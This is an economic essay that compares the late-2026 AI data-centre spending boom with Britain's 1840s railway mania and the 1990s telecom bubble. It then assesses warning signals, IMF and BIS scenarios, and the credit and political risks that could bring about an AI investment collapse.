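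*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) suggests a financial motive for circular financing. The more an AI developer spends on its investor's cloud, the higher the valuation it can justify in its next funding round, which raises the value of the cloud company's stake. This works only while new investors keep paying more for shares. Anthropic's customers, however, now pay it enough to cover its computing costs.

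If founders' ambitions drove the spending, the companies they control should be increasing it fastest. But third-quarter capex rose 118% from a year earlier at Amazon, where shares carry one vote each and no founder has a majority, compared with 114% at Alphabet and 80% at Meta, which founders control. Amazon and Microsoft told increasingly impatient investors in October that they would keep spending, according to Digital Journal's *Wall Street tech rout deepens on doubts over AI spending* (2026). Of these four companies, Meta is the likeliest to be spending on a founder's vision, but it accounts for only about a fifth of their total spending.

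The evidence from executive pay is less clear. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that the only financial measure in its executive pay was its shareholder return compared with that of other large American companies. Managers therefore lose money when investors dislike their spending. In July, for example, the shares fell more than 6% the day after Alphabet raised its capex forecast. But in 2025 Alphabet's capex rose 74% and its return beat 95% of those companies. In a year like that, the pay scheme rewards managers for joining the AI investment race.

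Falling demand would be a better test of why companies invest. If data centres were half empty, a company building for profit would cut its orders, while one defending its market might wait for its rivals to cut first. A founder building for prestige could continue until the money ran out. Computing power has been too scarce during this boom for anyone to see which of them would stop.

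## How do privately financed technology booms end?

In Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the American telecoms boom of the late 1990s, share prices fell first, then credit tightened, and construction fell last because companies had already committed to building. Investors lost heavily in both, but rail and bandwidth use kept growing every year.

### Britain's railway mania

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and lines that investors had financed in the 1830s were paying good dividends. Interest rates were low and the harvest was good. Within three years, promoters proposed more than a thousand new lines. The government did not pay for them, but companies needed Parliament's approval to force landowners to sell. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the mileage that Parliament approved and how much companies spent.

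| Year | Miles approved | Investment (£m) | During the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | The economy recovers |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | Shares peak; the Bank of England raises interest rates |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | Shares hold steady; harvests fail |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | Dividends peak; banks fail in October |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | Leading companies postpone new lines |
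| 1849 | | 24.8 | Shares reach their lowest point |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | |
| 1852 | | 9.7 | |

Railway approvals began to fall a year before spending, as NASA's appropriations did. Railway investment peaked at 7.3% of GDP in 1847, about three times the 2026 share of the four biggest AI spenders.

Almost all the money in Britain's railway boom came from individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) describes how they paid in instalments. Buyers put down a deposit, on average less than 10% of a share's full price, and the company "called" for the rest as it built. Suppose a share costs £20 and the buyer has paid £2. If investors decide the finished railway will be worth 10% more than it costs, the share is worth £4 and the buyer has doubled their money. If they decide it will be worth 10% less, the share is worth nothing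 and the buyer still owes £18.

Railway shares peaked in August 1845, while promoters were still launching companies. On 16 October the Bank of England raised its interest rate, which Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, links to the start of the long decline. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, found that shares in the established lines had fallen 18.5% by the end of November. They then held steady for a year, so the drop could easily have passed for a correction, but they began sliding again in January 1847. Dividends kept rising until July 1847, so anyone judging the industry by them would have thought it healthy for almost two years after share prices peaked.

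A wider credit crisis came in 1847. Food imports after the bad harvests drained gold from the Bank of England, and several banks failed in one week that October. Railway construction barely slowed. Companies kept building after shareholders lost their enthusiasm because a half-finished line earned nothing and a finished one would earn at least something, so this was not the sunk-cost mistake often blamed for Concorde. Shares bottomed out in October 1849, 64% below their peak, and by 1852 investment had fallen 78%. Companies had built a little over half the miles that Parliament approved.

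Odlyzko traces the railway losses to bad forecasts. Promoters projected a profit of about 7% a year and expected running costs to take 40% of revenue, so a line that cost £100 to build needed about £11.70 of revenue a year. In practice, construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue. With revenue 35% lower, the line would earn £3.80 a year on an outlay of £150, or 2.5%, when government bonds paid about 3%. Total railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the length of line in service grew 2.7-fold. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that accounting fraud, which the public blamed, hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them.

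He thinks investors had enough information to see this coming by mid-1846. Campbell is more forgiving. After allowing for the next few years' dividend growth, he found that railway shares were overpriced relative to other companies' shares in only 4 of 417 weeks. Investors foresaw short-term dividends but not later ones, and he doubts a regulator would have done better.

### American telecoms

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to more competition, and new carriers raced the established ones to lay optical fibre. Capital spending by telecoms and cable companies rose from $55 billion in 1996 to $118 billion in 2000, according to Brogan (2014), *Latest Data Show Broadband Investment Surged in 2013*.

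Part of this spending rested on a mistaken belief about how fast internet traffic was growing. Executives and analysts repeated a claim that it was doubling every hundred days. Traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was doubling roughly once a year. Over four years, doubling every hundred days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16. The Dallas Fed (2002) recalled expectations of "insatiable demand" for internet television, music downloads and live video. All three arrived, but too late to help the carriers that had borrowed to prepare for them.

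Rival carriers also built in the same places. In Washington, they dug up streets to lay fibre beside lines that others had laid a month earlier, until the mayor ordered a pause, according to Gerena of the Richmond Fed. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colours of light down one strand, so each fibre could carry far more data. Estimates at the time suggested that carriers were using about 5% or less of their long-distance fibre.

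Telecom carriers may have built fewer excess networks than it appeared. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that carriers owned from those they swapped with or leased from one another. It finds too many networks only when the swapped and leased routes are included.

Much of the money was borrowed, some of it from suppliers. Lucent, an American equipment maker, committed $5.7 billion of credit to its customers in 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, and its Canadian rival Nortel had $4.1 billion committed at the end of that year. A venture capitalist told CNN Money (2001) that suppliers had leased equipment to start-ups "without doing credit checks". In 2000 Nortel extended $150 million of credit to NETtel Communications, which filed for bankruptcy that October. By December the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million.

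Carriers' sales peaked in 1998, the first sign of trouble, according to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*. Technology shares peaked in March 2000. Telecoms companies accounted for 13.3% of the value of American corporate bond defaults that year and 25.8% in 2001, more than any other industry, according to the FDIC, the federal insurer of bank deposits. Carriers' capital spending fell later because they had signed two- or three-year building contracts. It fell only slightly in 2001, to $111 billion, then to $72 billion in 2002 and $57 billion in 2003, 52% below its peak. Spending on fixed lines fell by a larger percentage, from $79 billion in 2000 to $25 billion in 2004.

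As with the railways, there was a false recovery. In March 2002, the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom Woes Grow; Probe Widens* reported that hopes of an upturn had vanished after poor forecasts from Lucent and Nokia. Winstar, Teligent, PSINet and Global Crossing had already gone bankrupt. WorldCom, the second-largest long-distance carrier, followed in July after admitting to accounting fraud.

### Who used the track and the fibre

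British passengers and freight companies kept using the railways built in the 1840s, regardless of what shareholders earned. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) reports that another boom in the 1860s added about as much track again, although its promoters relied on opaque accounting and new kinds of finance to raise the money.

The fibre took longer to fill. By Brogan's figures, American data traffic grew 420-fold between 2000 and 2013, doubling about every eighteen months. If it had doubled every hundred days, the same growth would have taken less than two and a half years. Video made up more than four-fifths of the traffic in 2013.

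Customers and those who bought the networks after the crash benefited most. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had spent billions on its cables. New owners bought Iridium, a satellite phone network that had cost more than $5 billion, for about $25 million. Google bought unused fibre in the mid-2000s, and video companies reached viewers over lines that other companies' investors had paid for.

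A network bought at a low price costs much less to run. A carrier that borrowed $1 billion at 10% to build one owes $100 million a year in interest alone. If the carrier fails and a buyer borrows $100 million at the same rate to purchase the network, the buyer owes $10 million a year, so it can charge far less and still make a profit.

American carriers' spending has never returned to its 2000 level, even before adjusting for inflation. It reached $102.4 billion in 2022, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024), and was $89.6 billion in 2024, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025). Telecoms investment collapsed by the test of lasting spending, although use of the networks grew enormously.

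### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez sees this pattern as the normal life of a major technology. Her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting roughly half a century. In the first half, installation, investors pour money into a new technology, become over-excited and build too much. A crash ruins many of them but leaves the infrastructure. The second half, deployment, follows a turning point that may last years. During deployment, "the fabric of the whole economy is rewoven" around the technology, as Perez puts it in a passage quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery.

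Perez thinks deployment requires governments to control finance and help markets grow, and that the length of the slump depends on how well they do it. Lebdioui (2025), who interviewed her, reports that she is writing a sequel about how governments, businesses and civil society bring about the good years.

The railways, one of her main examples, do not divide neatly into one period of building and one of use, because Britain had three railway booms within about thirty years. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, shows that the boom of the 1830s was wildly speculative and still made money for investors. Shares fell early, but the companies finished their lines. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) adds that by 1843 and 1844 investors were earning more than government bonds paid. The larger boom of the 1840s ruined investors, and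 another followed in the 1860s.

Perez could reply that her phases describe a whole economy over decades and that the crash of the late 1840s marked the turning point. But if historians can choose the decisive crash afterwards, the theory is of little help to anyone living through a boom. It is also unclear where AI belongs in the theory. The present spending could be the installation phase of a new revolution, with a crash still ahead, or AI could be a late product of the computer revolution, whose decisive crash may already have come in 2000.

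### Many exits instead of one vote

Congress could end the supersonic airliner with a single vote, but the railway and telecoms booms depended on many investors, lenders and suppliers who each decided separately. Each withdrawal made others more likely. Calls for capital pushed railway share prices down further as buyers struggled to pay. Nortel cut its credit commitments by almost a third in the first three months of 2001, so its weaker customers had less money for equipment and Nortel made fewer sales.

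Private spending fell a long way but did not stop. Telecoms companies invested slightly more in 2003 than in 1996, before adjusting for inflation, and railway companies invested twice as much in 1852 as in 1843. Their customers were still paying for phone calls and train tickets, whereas the supersonic airliner and the Moon landings had no buyers other than governments.

### What carries over to AI

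The delay between a fall in share prices and a fall in construction probably applies to AI too. Leases and chip orders bind AI companies much as building contracts bound the telecom carriers, so their capital spending could keep rising well after their shares fell. Investors could also lose heavily while revenue grows, as railway shareholders lost most of their money while railway revenue doubled. Suppliers are again supporting their customers financially, and Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus alone is far larger than Lucent's lending.

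The assets left behind by an AI bust would lose their value sooner than fibre did. If companies built ten times the capacity they needed and demand then doubled every eighteen months, as data traffic did after 2000, filling that capacity would take five years. Fibre would still be usable by then, but a server expected to last six years would be nearly worn out or obsolete. Buildings and electricity connections would keep more of their value, but they are the smaller part of the spending. Because companies would have to replace their chips within a few years, however, orders might recover sooner than orders for fibre did.

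The biggest AI spenders are also much stronger financially than the new telecom carriers were. Those carriers depended on outside money from the start and failed when it stopped. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could cut their orders and live on the cash from their older businesses. OpenAI, and developers that borrow against a single tenant's lease, are closer to the carriers' position in 2000.

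The return on a more capable AI model is harder to predict than the return on a railway line. Railway promoters could count the travellers already using the road, and their line often had no competitor on its route, yet they still badly overestimated revenue. AI developers cannot count customers for abilities that no model has yet, and a competitor may offer the same abilities within months. They could also underestimate revenue, because a better model may have uses they never planned for, whereas the number of possible passengers between two towns is limited.

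## What would an AI investment collapse look like, and are there signs of one?

An AI investment collapse would be a large fall in capital spending that lasted for years. In autumn 2026 the biggest spenders were still planning increases, but there were signs of trouble elsewhere. Investors now saw a much higher risk of default among companies that build data centres with borrowed money, and American voters had just backed limits on new sites.

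A reasonable test for a collapse is a 40% fall in investment that lasts at least two years. That is between the cut of about a third from which missile defence recovered and NASA's 46% cut, after inflation, between 1965 and 1970. Annual spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would have to fall from about $730 billion to about $440 billion, roughly what they spent in 2025. Their spending has grown so fast that this would undo only one year's increase.

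Slower growth in spending would not meet the test for a collapse, though it would hurt suppliers. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in both 2027 and 2028. Spending would still be at a record in 2028, but a chipmaker whose sales follow it would grow by 37% in 2027 and not at all in 2028. If investors had bought its shares expecting years of growth, the price could halve even though none of the four companies had cut its budget.

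### Two sell-offs that changed little

Technology shares fell hard twice in 2025, and AI spending rose after both falls. On 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model that the company said was cheap to train. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. On 3 and 4 April, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell nearly 6% each day because President Trump had announced high tariffs. Alphabet still raised its capex by 74% that year, and the four big companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

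A lower share price doesn't take cash out of Amazon's business. It matters more to companies that sell shares to pay for construction, as Alphabet and Anthropic did in 2026, and it can frighten lenders. In 2025 the big companies hardly needed to sell shares or borrow, but by late 2026 their spare cash had shrunk a lot. Trump also suspended most of the tariffs within a week, but the limits on data centres that voters backed in 2026 will be harder to reverse.

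### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares were falling before the election. American interest rates had risen late in the summer, hurting "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow heavily to rent out AI chips. The Nasdaq set a record on 6 October. The next week, during the International Monetary Fund (IMF) annual meetings in Bangkok, worries about borrowing costs and AI developers' profits pulled down chip shares and CoreWeave's bonds. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed their share sales, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

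On Tuesday 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters also overwhelmingly approved candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Most investors were pleased at first. The Dow Jones index of large companies rose 3% on Wednesday, its best day after a midterm election since 1982 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Data-centre shares fell that day, and the selling spread on Thursday.

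The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November and closed almost 12% below its October record. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, lost $2.5 trillion according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), or $2.3 trillion according to Stanciuc. The losses were very uneven.

| Company | Business | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | 17% |
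| Nebius | Neocloud | 15% |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | 10% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | 7% |
| Microsoft | Cloud and software | 3.6% |
| Amazon | Cloud and retail | 2.2% |
| Alphabet | Cloud and advertising | 2.2% |

Nvidia's shares were down for the year, about five weeks after the company reached a record value of $5.7 trillion. CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value in a month.

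The price of a credit default swap, which is insurance against a company's default, shows more directly how lenders see the company. For CoreWeave it reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so insuring $10 million of its debt would cost about $1.27 million a year. A common rule of thumb estimates the yearly chance of default by dividing that rate by the share of their money that lenders would lose. If they lost 60%, the price implies a 21% chance of default each year, or about two in three over five years. The true chance is probably lower because sellers charge extra for taking the risk, but few companies with such prices can borrow easily. Intel's price also set a record, at 149.7 basis points, which implies about a 2.5% chance a year by the same rule.

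Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the country to disappear and up to 20% to face much longer delays. The two estimates could both be right, because UBS measured capacity due in one year and Ives counted sites.

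Politics probably explains only part of the day's losses. A limit on new data centres makes existing ones scarcer, which should help companies that already have chips to rent out, yet the neoclouds were among the biggest losers. The limit may explain some of this, because CoreWeave's value depends on sites it has yet to open. But their fall also fits a worry about debt that had begun weeks before the vote, and the election may have prompted nervous investors to act on it.

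Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) quotes a strategist who noted that volatility had not reached the extremes at which investors have historically given up and selling has ended. He was right that more selling could follow. In the week of 16 November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and prices had partly rebounded by the 26th, according to Morningstar. The Bank of England thought hedge funds had made the swings worse by cutting their borrowing, but it saw little effect on other markets. Anthropic still sold $81 billion of shares on the 19th, though analysts had wondered after the election whether it would have to wait.

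### What the companies said about 2027

In October, before the vote, Amazon and Alphabet told investors that they would spend considerably more in 2027. On 4 November Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told a conference that building data centres in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was now asking whether it needed to build abroad. As Oreskovic reports her remarks, she was talking about where companies would build and did not hint at a smaller budget.

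Ives still expected the large technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but he now expected growth to peak that year rather than in 2028 or 2029. Three weeks after the sell-off, the Bank of England said it expected AI businesses to need even more financing next year.

Microsoft was reportedly tightening its oversight of some projects that Nebius and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, are building. This could be a first step towards backing out, but Microsoft could equally be impatient with delays, since it had lowered its 2026 forecast in October only because outside suppliers were late.

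Investment plans for 2027 are a poor guide to 2028. American telecom carriers spent almost as much in 2001 as in 2000 because they had signed contracts before their shares fell.

### Ten signals to watch

The warning levels in this table are judgements based mostly on how earlier booms and programmes ended. The readings are the latest available at the end of November 2026.

| Group | Signal | Precedent | Warning level | Latest reading |
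|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Free cash flow of the four biggest spenders | New telecom carriers relied on outside money from the start | Below zero over twelve months | $62bn, down from $209bn a year earlier |
| Money | Bond sales and spreads (the extra interest a company pays over the government) | Telecoms firms' share of US bond defaults doubled in 2001 | A hyperscaler postpones a sale or pays clearly more than firms with the same rating | Sales still growing; hyperscalers issue 10% of investment-grade bonds |
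| Money | Default insurance | Nortel cut its credit to customers by almost a third in early 2001 | 1,000 basis points | CoreWeave 1,268; Intel 150 |
| Demand | Cloud revenue growth | British railway revenue doubled from 1845 to 1850, but the length of line grew 2.7-fold | Slower growth at all three clouds for two quarters | 56% in a year; AWS and Google Cloud speeding up |
| Demand | Chip rental prices | Carriers used about 5% of their long-distance fibre | Rents fall and cloud margins shrink | Margins widening; Anthropic paid extra for short-term computing |
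| Demand | Cancelled commitments | British railways left almost half their approved miles unbuilt | A large company pays to leave signed leases | Alphabet's commitments rose from $707bn to $924bn in three months |
| Politics | Votes and moratoria | The House ended funding for the supersonic airliner by 11 votes | A leading data-centre state stops new sites | Voters backed limits on 3 November |
| Politics | Permits | The ban on supersonic flight over land | More than half of planned US capacity blocked | UBS: about 30% of 2028 additions at risk |
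| Technology | Stalled gains | Expert systems could not grow beyond narrow tasks | Customers stop paying more for better models | Models still improving fast; Anthropic's existing customers spend nine times as much as a year ago |
| Technology | Efficiency that leaves chips idle | The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025 | Use grows more slowly than prices fall | Use of Amazon's Bedrock up 17-fold, spending by large customers up nearly sevenfold |

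Default insurance is the only indicator past its warning level, and only for one neocloud. The four companies' combined free cash flow is close to its own. It fell by $89 billion between the twelve months to June and the twelve months to September, and another fall that size would take it below zero. The companies could still keep building, but they would need money from lenders and shareholders for the first time since the boom began.

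The demand signals deserve the most weight because repayment to lenders depends on revenue. These signals look healthy, except that OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months, which the table does not show. Commitments may be the best early sign of a downturn, but they are hard to track because companies report them only quarterly and inconsistently.

Chip rental prices would react fastest to surplus capacity. The widening margins and Anthropic's purchases are indirect evidence, and both date from the third quarter, before the sell-off.

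A single warning sign is weak evidence of a collapse. The efficiency signal appeared in January 2025, but the forecast behind it was wrong, at least for the next two years, because customers used much more AI when it became cheaper.

### The IMF's three futures

The IMF slightly raised its main forecast for world economic growth in 2026 to 3.1%, mainly because of strong AI investment, and expects growth of 3.4% in 2027 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). That investment has helped to offset the economic effects of the war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel. The forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

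The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) accompanies its forecast with a risk assessment that includes alternative scenarios, three of which concern AI. *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026), a Chinese interview with the IMF economist Deniz Igan, gives the assumptions and results of those three.

| Scenario | Assumptions | World GDP compared with the main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | AI raises productivity by 0.8% over ten years, two-thirds of it in the first five | 0.6% higher by 2029, almost 1% in the long run |
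| Capacity bottleneck | Asian hardware makers cannot keep up, so prices jump and productivity gains come late | 0.2% higher by 2029 |
| Market correction | Productivity gains disappoint, American shares fall 20% and credit becomes much tighter | 1.1% lower by 2028 |

In the IMF's market correction scenario, GDP would be 1.8% lower in the United States, or nearly $600 billion a year, and 1.7% lower in Asia. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was most likely.

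凤凰网 puts the worst-case loss at up to 1.3 percentage points of world growth in 2028. That would normally leave GDP about 1.3% lower, compared with Igan's 1.1%, so the figure may come from a harsher variant.

The worst case would hurt about twice as much by 2028 as the best case would help by 2029, partly because a crash does its damage within months while companies take years to change how they work. Georgieva (2026), who heads the IMF, is more hopeful about the long run in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*. She thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year for a decade. That would raise world output by about 5%, far more than in the best case, though the main forecast may already include part of this gain.

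In the bottleneck scenario, competition for scarce hardware would leave American inflation 0.4 points higher by 2028, and the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate by about 0.7 points. Neoclouds would then pay more to borrow even though AI was succeeding. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may already be large enough to push up interest rates around the world.

### How the BIS thinks about a bust

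The IMF examines how disappointment with AI would affect the economy. Rungcharoenkitkul's model of the AI race focuses more on how much companies have committed by the time disappointment comes. "The larger the boom, the deeper the eventual bust," he writes, as quoted by PYMNTS.

Suppose, for example, that a company expects $50 billion of data centres to earn $90 billion over their life, and $100 billion of data centres to earn $150 billion, because it would serve the most valuable customers first. If AI turns out to be half as productive as expected, as in the BIS's scenario, the smaller project earns $45 billion and loses $5 billion, while the larger one earns $75 billion and loses $25 billion. Doubling the investment raises the possible gain from $40 billion to $50 billion and the possible loss from $5 billion to $25 billion.

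Rungcharoenkitkul compares AI with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and the dotcom boom, all of which ended in sharp corrections. AI investment is on course to outgrow all of them after only three years, measured from the low point before each boom.

This warning is less precise than the IMF's because it puts no date on a bust, and those booms are remembered largely because they ended badly. It does give the number to watch, commitments relative to likely revenue. Three central banks put commitments at $3 trillion to $4 trillion, and Anthropic alone has committed to pay its suppliers about eleven times its annualised revenue.

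### If credit dries up

A credit squeeze would reach the neoclouds first. If a company's unsecured borrowing costs roughly the government's rate plus the price of default insurance, CoreWeave would pay about 17% a year. Wachter and Wachter assume in their model that AI equipment returns 15% after the cost of replacing what wears out, so at 17% every new data centre would lose money. In practice, neoclouds can borrow more cheaply against a contract with a strong customer, so they could probably finish sites that Microsoft or Meta had already agreed to rent, but they would struggle to start others.

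AI developers that spend more than they earn would be the next to stop. OpenAI's revenue covered a little under half its costs in the third quarter, so without new investors or lenders it would have to cut its spending roughly in half. Anthropic could cover its current computing bills, but not the growth in its commitments.

Their trouble would spread to the companies that financed them. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 circular deals made since 2023 that the IMF examined. Investors, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into weaker AI firms and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one of those firms fails, its backer can lose the value of its shares, its loans and the promised sales at once, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk". A handful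 of firms hold most of the money and made most of the promises, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026), so the failure of one could matter a great deal.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would be the last to stop investing, if they stopped at all. Their operations brought in about $700 billion in the twelve months to September, and they had $62 billion left after spending about $640 billion on capex. Without outside money, they could keep spending at close to the 2026 rate if they gave up dividends and share buybacks, but they could reach $1 trillion in 2027 only if their earnings grew quickly. A fall from $1 trillion to $700 billion would be a 30% drop, which would be painful but not a collapse.

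It would become one if their own cash earnings then fell by about a seventh, to $600 billion. That could happen if AI developers cut their cloud bills and a recession hurt advertising and shopping. Meta would probably cut first, because it has no comparable cloud business and cannot easily rent out its spare capacity.

Vamvakidis and Wu point out that high public debt and returning inflation leave governments less room than in the past to support the economy after a shock.

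### If voters block the building

A political block on data centres would work more slowly and hit different companies. Congress ended the supersonic airliner by refusing to fund it, but it cannot do the same to private data centres, and Trump could veto a law against them. States and local authorities hold most of the power because they decide on land, water and electricity connections, so investors closely watched the governors' races and Texas, Georgia and Ohio. As in the campaign against the airliner, opponents who agree on little else can vote together.

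A moratorium normally stops new approvals but leaves approved sites alone, so companies would keep building for a year or two, which is presumably why UBS looked at 2028. Land and power developers without permits would stop first. Makers of chips and electrical equipment would then lose orders they had expected, which fits the falls at AMD and GE Vernova on 5 November.

The effect on total spending would be smaller than the headlines suggested. About 70% of hyperscaler capital spending is in the United States. If companies planned to spend $1 trillion in 2028 and lost the full 30% of American capacity that UBS considers at risk, their spending would fall by about $210 billion. The remaining $790 billion would still exceed their 2026 spending. To cut the total by 40%, opponents would have to block about 57% of American building, and none of it could move abroad.

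Some of it would move abroad, as McCormick suggested, but foreign sites also need electricity and local consent, and American chip export rules limit which countries could host it.

Delays could still do damage because developers borrow to build. A developer that borrows $10 billion at 10% pays $1 billion in interest for each year its data centre is unfinished, and its tenant pays no rent until it opens. A hyperscaler can absorb a year of that, but a neocloud with CoreWeave's borrowing costs may not be able to. Even a temporary moratorium in one large state could therefore bankrupt companies whose sites were only a few months from approval.
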